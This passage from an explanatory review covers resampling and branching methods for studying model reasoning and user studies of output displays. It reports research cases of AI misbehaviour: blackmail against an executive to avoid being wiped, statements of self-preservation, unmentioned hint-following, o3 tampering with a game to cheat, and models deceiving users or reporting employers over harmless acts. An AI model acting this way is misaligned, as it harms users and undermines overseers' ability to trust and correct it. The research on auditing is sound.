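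Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The two methods measure partly different things, so this modestly supports the ranking of individual sentences.

### Deleting, editing and resampling

Researchers have often tested a reasoning step by deleting or rewriting it. The two methods leave the model with different text to work from, so they test different things.

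| Method | Text the model continues from | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one sentence | All the others, including those that built on it | A step whose result appears again later |
| Insert a handwritten sentence | Text the model might never have written | The effect of a similar thought in the model's own words |
| Force an immediate answer | Everything so far, plus a request for the answer | A plan the model has not carried out yet |
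| Resample from the sentence | Only the text before it | A step the model writes again a little later |

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that experiments on single steps, including deleting them, were uninformative. It attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning, which lets a model recover the right answer from the remaining steps. In the base-16 problem, deleting sentence 13 would leave the decimal conversion in place, so the model could still read off 19.

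*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared inserted sentences with resampled ones. It used a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a sentence of doubt or ethical concern to the model's reasoning. They wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and copied the rest from different models or runs. For the resampled version, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

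Handwritten and copied sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little on average, while resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate changes differed less, with the model changing its plan in the surrounding text after 67.4% of resampled sentences and 64.7% of handwritten ones. The resampled sentences' advantage must come from wording that fits the context, since the model would process the same words identically if a person typed them. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expressed doesn't matter.

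### Steps that come back

Resampling also has a redundancy problem. If the model omits a sentence about the affair but mentions the affair two sentences later, the outcome may not change, even though the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again wherever the idea returns, and they call the number of interventions needed to remove it the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's effect using only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

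The experiment covered four reasoning models, with 20 blackmail transcripts from each and 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival outweighs ethics, disappeared after about one to four interventions. Removing them changed the outcomes by 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If two outcomes are about equally likely, this is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 rollouts. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

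The result for plans is partly a product of the method. A rollout that never again mentions a threatening email is unlikely to end with one, regardless of the original sentence's effect. Selecting such rollouts would tend to exaggerate the importance of ideas associated with blackmail, which makes the null result for self-preservation more convincing. But that result concerns only written sentences, and Macar and colleagues say it doesn't settle whether the models have some form of self-preservation that they don't write down.

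They also studied influences that the reasoning never mentions. They gave a model exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favored a wrong answer. In 40 cases where the model followed the hint without mentioning it, they copied the first part of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 endings. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, so an investigator looking for one deceptive statement would probably not find it.

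### How few steps change the answer

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that most reasoning steps have little effect on a model's final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at each step of solutions to mathematics problems by small Qwen3 models. They define a step's advantage as the change in the chance of reaching the original final answer, and count the step as consequential if that change is durable and almost certainly exceeds 10 percentage points. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps met this standard with extended reasoning mode off, and even fewer did with it on.

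Du and colleagues criticize two features of *Thought Anchors*. First, KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence makes correct answers more or less likely. In the earlier example, a sentence that raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 80% scores 0.58 nats, and one that lowers it from 80% to 30% scores 0.53, although the advantages are +50 and −50 points. Second, the filter for different meanings becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same next sentence, because few rollouts remain to compare.

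Advantage can also be misleading. If a model reliably performs a necessary calculation, the chance of a correct answer is already high before the calculation appears, so the step has zero advantage even though the answer depends on it.

Reading the text is a poor way to find consequential steps. In one geometry solution, the model twice suspected a mistake in nearly the same words. The first suspicion changed nothing, while the second exposed a sign error and raised the chance of the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps, even the best scored far below the maximum that noise in the data allows. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% of it on correct ones.

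In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities of possible answers after each reasoning step. They found that models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in one step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Their method resembles forcing an answer more than sampling a set of rollouts. It shows when the answer can be read from these probabilities, which may be long after a plan has made that answer likely.

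### Rewinding agents

An agent's transcript also records actions, such as commands, and their results, and an investigator can branch between actions. Gerson and Aditya did this in January 2026 with OpenAI's o3, whose API does not let outsiders restart its reasoning mid-sentence. The model had to beat a very strong opponent at an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe, and it could buy a hint with points or cheat by tampering with the game. Gerson and Aditya took four runs and sampled 20 continuations from before and after each action.

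In two of the runs, o3 tried early on to read the opponent's source code. It got only an error message, which revealed nothing about the opponent, but the attempt made it more likely to cheat. In the others, o3 went straight to the practice game, which made it more likely to buy a hint. In one of these runs, the share of samples in which it bought a hint rose from about 50% to 80%. With 20 samples, the 95% interval around 50% spans roughly 30% to 70%, so the consistent pattern is better evidence than any one figure. GPT-5 did not show the effect.

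Rewinding an agent's text doesn't undo what the agent did. If it deleted a file, a new continuation would start with that file still missing. Dreadnode's software for testing agents therefore has separate modes. One regenerates a single reply without running any tools. Another restores the files, then lets the agent continue from the chosen point and run its tools again.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives the investigator's job to another model, called the auditor. A researcher describes a scenario, and the auditor plays the user and invents the tools and their results. The auditor can also roll back the conversation or prefill the tested model's reply (write its opening words). A viewer shows the resulting branches side by side, as Loom does. Early auditors rarely rolled back after a refusal and kept pressing the same request, so the developers changed the auditor's instructions to encourage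 rollbacks.

In a trial of Petri with 14 models and 111 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had the most concerning scores for deceiving users. Several models also tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, sometimes over harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

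In Petri, the auditor picks where to go back and what to try next, so the branches are not random samples. This makes Petri good at finding behavior but poor at measuring how common it is. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. A researcher who finds a worrying branch can measure how often the behavior occurs by resampling from a fixed point before it.

Docent, from the research organization Transluce, helps people find such points in transcripts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It uses language models to search for broken tasks, faulty setups and unexpected behavior. Transluce used it to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The investigation compared failed and successful runs of the same task. Two runs usually differ in many ways, so the comparison only suggests a cause. To test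 that cause, a researcher would branch just before the suspected mistake and see how often the agent succeeds when it doesn't make the mistake.

### Cost and classification

The number of continuations is the number of positions times the alternatives at each position times the samples for each alternative. For a 100-token answer with two likely tokens at every position, 30 samples of each make 6,000 continuations. Doubling the length of the answer doubles the positions and roughly doubles the length of each continuation, so the experiment generates about four times as many tokens.

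Sentence resampling involves fewer positions but much longer texts. An average solution in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, so resampling 100 times at each one takes about 14,400 rollouts. If each rollout is half as long as the original solution, together they contain around 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues think the method requires too much computation for monitoring models in real time.

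Researchers can reduce the number of samples they take at each point. Bigelow and colleagues found similar numbers of change points with 10 to 20 samples per token as with 30. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of a résumé, resampled only once at each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. This method can show that remarks about being overqualified tend to lead to rejection, but it can't establish the effect of an individual sentence.

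Every method also needs a rule for deciding which outcomes are the same. Bigelow and colleagues found that their second model sometimes treated two wordings of one answer as different answers, which can look like a fork. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are fairly easy to match. Blackmail is harder, because a model has to judge whether an email is a veiled threat or a professional appeal. If the model is more likely to label an email a threat when it contains certain words, a sentence that changes only the email's wording will appear to change the behavior. People can check for this by labeling a random sample of outcomes without knowing which branch each came from.

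### Forks and mechanisms

A fork shows which text changed the outcome, but not how the model's computation produced the change. In the tic-tac-toe game, Gerson and Aditya could not explain why a failed attempt to read the code led to cheating. They suggest that an expressed wish to maximize the score might be the reason, but did not test this. The attempt may have made later text about exploits more likely, or it may have moved the model toward a character who breaks rules, and both would produce the same proportions.

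Tools that read a model's internal activity don't yet fill this gap reliably. In a 2026 project from Anthropic's fellowship program, an AI agent looked for unexpected behavior in transcripts, edited the prompts that led to it and measured the effect of each edit over 30 responses. Other agents then tried to predict the effects. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the results no more accurately than agents that had only read the transcript.

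## How the displays affect the people who use them: user studies

Most people who use Loom or a probability display form their opinion of a model by reading, although a program can count outcomes without anyone reading a tree. Several research groups have tested experimentally whether similar displays help, using lists, grids, graphs and highlighted text rather than Loom itself.

### A graph compared with a list

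*Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a program that draws many outputs from the same prompt as one graph. Each word is a node, and words from different outputs share a node if they match or have similar meanings. Each output is a continuous line through the graph. Reif and colleagues also tried a tree of words, which clearly showed where outputs had the same opening. But a tree's branches never rejoin, so it can't show outputs returning to the same phrase after differing in a name, as they often do. Loom's trees have the same limitation.

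In three online experiments, participants played the role of game designers checking prompts that generate descriptions of monsters and places. Each participant used both the graph and a plain scrollable list.

| Task | Participants analyzed | More accurate display | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two sets of outputs is more varied | 36 of 47 | Graph | 12 (3 to 21) |
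| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 26 of 44 | List | 5.7 (1.5 to 9.8) |
| Compare 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts | 40 of 40 | List | 10 (4 to 16) |

The graph helped people judge overall variety, and the list helped them with details, such as which name appeared most often or which prompt had probably produced a given sentence. Yet in all three experiments, participants said the graph was better for understanding the range and distribution of outputs, so users' belief that they understand a distribution is weak evidence that they do.

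The variety task used a rough standard of correctness. The two sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the set with the higher temperature always counted as the right answer. With a gap that small, the lower-temperature set could easily be more varied by chance. A higher temperature may also change only the wording. When Reif and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, it answered Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and varied only the phrasing.

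For the detailed questions, the correct answers were based on the 20 outputs on the screen. A perfect score shows that someone read those outputs accurately, but not that they could predict the next 20. The analysis also left out people who ran out of time on one of the displays, 18 of the 44 participants in the single-prompt experiment. If most of them ran out of time on the graph, the published comparison makes the graph look better than it was.

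The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure. Stories about Seattle, generated at temperature 1, produced a graph too tangled to read. Long fiction from a base model, the usual material in Loom, would probably be about as hard to read.

### When the answers disagree

Seeing several outputs might also lead people to trust a model less. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 online participants in the US and the UK. Each participant read one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The passages were edited ChatGPT answers, some giving the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others giving Germany. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability on a seven-point scale.

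Disagreement between passages lowered the ratings by 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension by 0.13. Both effects are small, and the comprehension effect appeared only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as the share of passages that were correct. In separate analyses of the groups, disagreement improved comprehension for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

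Lee and colleagues also asked participants for their own answer before they read anything. The table combines their figures on how many people switched to the AI's answer after starting with a different one. Where three passages disagreed, "the AI's answer" means the one that two of them gave.

| Participant's first answer | One passage, or several that agreed | Three passages that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
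| Wrong, while the AI's was right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right, while the AI's was wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people more cautious. They were about 25 percentage points less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so there is no sign in these figures that disagreement helped them tell which answer to believe. The groups are small, and we can't tell from a single question about Nobel prizes how people would react to other topics.

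In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 university students three displays in turn: one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same color. The display had no statistically significant effect on questionnaire measures of workload, trust or how humanlike the model seemed. Reif and colleagues cite this study as showing that a single response fosters undue trust. The results don't support that claim, but they don't rule it out either, because a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

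In the interviews, some students treated agreement between answers as a sign of accuracy. One said that if the main answer were always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google". A logic puzzle from the same study shows why this is risky. Keira, Clarissa and Olive come from different families. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest and has a sister. The correct answer is Clarissa, the only one who can have an elder brother. Eight of the ten GPT-4 answers that Swoopes and colleagues print begin by naming Keira, so anyone who went with the majority would have been wrong, though some of the eight go on to contradict themselves.

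Students also interpreted the variety in the model's answers in conflicting ways. One concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about, another that it was very knowledgeable, and two others found varied answers more humanlike. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants thought the AI had become confused or was drawing on a database. Seeing different answers doesn't by itself teach people that the software samples them from a probability distribution.

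### Fifty outputs on one page

Comparing two models requires more outputs than most people want to read. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that arranges outputs in a grid, highlights matching or unusual text, and can group similar sentences. The paper compares it with a plain list in a study of 24 graduate students.

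In one task, students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The new interface made no significant difference to how long this took or how willing they were to send the result. In another task, students had up to ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed significantly more with the new interface and worked longer, an average of 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8.

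Gero and colleagues counted the differences without checking whether they reflected real differences between the models. Two sets of 25 answers from the same model would also differ by chance. If a model recommends making a schedule in 30% of its answers, the number of answers with this advice will differ by five or more between two such sets about one time in six. A useful control would give some students two sets from one model and count the differences they report. Without it, the result shows that the interface helped people notice more differences, but some of those may have been due to chance.

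### Colored probabilities

Studies of probability displays have mostly tested whether the displays help people do a particular task. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) tested whether coloring each word by its rank in a language model's predictions helps readers spot machine-written text. The top 10 predictions are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and anything lower purple. Human writers use low-ranked words more often, so their texts contain more red and purple.

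In the study, 35 students in a language-technology class judged whether texts were real. Each student saw five texts without colors and then, after a short tutorial, five with them. Each set contained two *New York Times* passages, two from GPT-2 and one from Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated reporting system. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

This is a large improvement, but 54.2% is a very low starting point. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%. The colored round always came second, so the gain includes any effect of practice and the tutorial. Gehrmann and colleagues also sampled the GPT-2 texts at temperature 0.7, which favors high-ranked words. At temperature 1, GPT-2 would produce more words marked red and purple, and the colors would probably help less.

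Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested whether highlighting improbable tokens helps programmers find mistakes. They gave 30 employees of a large technology company three exercises, each with a flawed solution from code-davinci-002, and ten minutes to fix each one. Each programmer did one exercise without highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had edited while fixing the same code.

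| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Tests the code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens the programmer changed | n/a | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Rating of the highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens was no more helpful than having no highlights. Programmers changed 26% of the highlighted tokens, not much more than the 19% they changed in the unhighlighted text around them. They worked significantly faster with highlights based on other people's edits than with highlights based on probability. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant.

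One of the solutions shows why probability was a poor guide to errors. The highlights marked "def", which correctly began a function, because code-davinci-002 had several reasonable ways to begin and so gave it a low probability. They missed "end", which isn't a Python keyword, because the model gave it a high probability.

The highlights based on edits were a best case because they drew on other people's corrections to the same code. They show that well-placed highlights can help, but not that a tool could place them as well in new code. The probability highlights distracted these programmers and failed to help them, but a researcher who wants to know where a text could have gone differently needs that same information.

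### Overload, percentages and the first answer

More text can overwhelm people, though some can handle more than others. Some of Gero and colleagues' students found nine emails at once too much, while others liked being able to glance between them. In the GROVE experiments, participants called the graph "visually dense" and complained that they had to remember what they had read 20 lines earlier when using the list. Swoopes and colleagues found that students didn't report a significantly higher workload with ten answers, but suggest the students may not have read them thoroughly. Lee and colleagues think people given three passages may have skimmed them and gone with the majority.

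There is less evidence about whether people trust displayed percentages too much. When Vasconcelos and colleagues showed programmers several designs, the programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities. However, none of these studies measured whether a figure such as 97% beside a wrong answer makes people more likely to believe the answer. An experiment could show all participants the same answers, show the percentages to only half of them, and compare how often each group accepts wrong answers with high probabilities.

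The order in which people read answers also matters. In *One vs. Many*, participants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the question about the main answer when the incorrect passage came first, assuming they read from left to right. The effect could be larger in Loom, where a user may extend the first child before reading its siblings, but these studies don't test that. Software could reduce the risk by shuffling siblings and showing all of them before the user can extend one.

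### Short sessions and months of exploration

These participants did very different work from the people who explored base models with Loom. Half of the participants in Lee and colleagues' study finished in under seven minutes, and sessions in Swoopes and colleagues' study took about an hour. Researchers chose the prompts and usually generated the outputs in advance. Explorers such as janus chose their own prompts, worked for months, and could generate more text whenever they wanted to test a hunch.

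Practice might overcome some of the difficulties seen in short sessions. As participants repeated the variety task, their accuracy rose slightly faster with the graph than with the list. But longer use also gives curation more time to skew what a person has read. And those who kept exploring for months, such as Loom's five beta users, were probably the ones who enjoyed it.

The people closest to these explorers took part in interviews and case studies. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, who often sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a model. Before she had API access, one researcher recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts in ChatGPT hundreds of times.

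Gero and colleagues also ran eight case studies, each lasting one to two hours, in which people worked on their own tasks. Someone developing a prompt for a web application looked at 50 outputs, more than she had previously been willing to read, and found one failure that would have broken the program. The discovery was useful, but one failure in 50 is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11%. A creative writer who often read hundreds of outputs tried to continue stories with the new interface, but the continuations varied too much for the similar-sentence feature to highlight anything.

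The studies also used different kinds of models. Those that used the base models GPT-2 and code-davinci-002 asked people to detect fake text or fix code. Lee and colleagues and Swoopes and colleagues asked what people thought of the model itself, but they used tuned models. Neither these studies nor the user study of generAItor's beam-search tree tested whether a tree interface gives people more accurate beliefs about a base model.

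### An experiment that would test the tree

To measure how accurate people's beliefs about the model are, researchers need to know how it actually behaves. They could use an open-weight base model to generate 2,000 continuations of each of a dozen unfinished stories, like the one about the nurse, at temperature 1. By labeling the continuations, they could estimate how often, for example, the nurse reports her mistake or the patient dies, with a standard error of at most 1.1 percentage points.

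The researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of three interfaces for an hour:

- a text box that shows one continuation at a time
- a list of complete stories, each generated separately
- Loom, with its usual tree

Everyone could generate the same number of tokens, so the amount of available text couldn't explain a difference in results. The list is the most important comparison because if Loom and the list both improved results over the text box by the same amount, the benefit would come from seeing many continuations and not from the tree.

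Afterward, participants would estimate the percentage of stories in which each outcome occurs. Half the questions would be about stories they had explored and half about new ones, to separate knowledge of the model from memory of particular texts. The penalty for each estimate would be its squared error. If the nurse reports her mistake in 12% of stories and a participant says 40%, the penalty is 0.28², or about 0.078. Someone who read 20 separate stories and counted perfectly would typically be off by about 7 points, for a penalty of about 0.005, which is a realistic target for the list.

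Participants would also answer conditional questions, such as how often the patient dies once the nurse has lied. They should answer these more accurately with Loom than with the list, but may estimate overall rates less accurately, because of how Loom's trees grow. Researchers could measure anchoring by randomizing which child appears at the top and checking whether participants' estimates lean toward that child's outcome.

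Another group could only read trees that other participants had built. If the readers made the same errors as the builders, the selection of text would be the likely cause. If the readers' estimates were more accurate, steering may have biased the builders.

About 64 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. An hour is still too short to reproduce what the explorers did, so the researchers could also recruit experienced Loom users. Each would spend several weeks with two unfamiliar base models, one in Loom and one in the list, with the pairing and order randomized. They should also make estimates before they start, because someone with years of practice may already predict a new base model fairly accurately.
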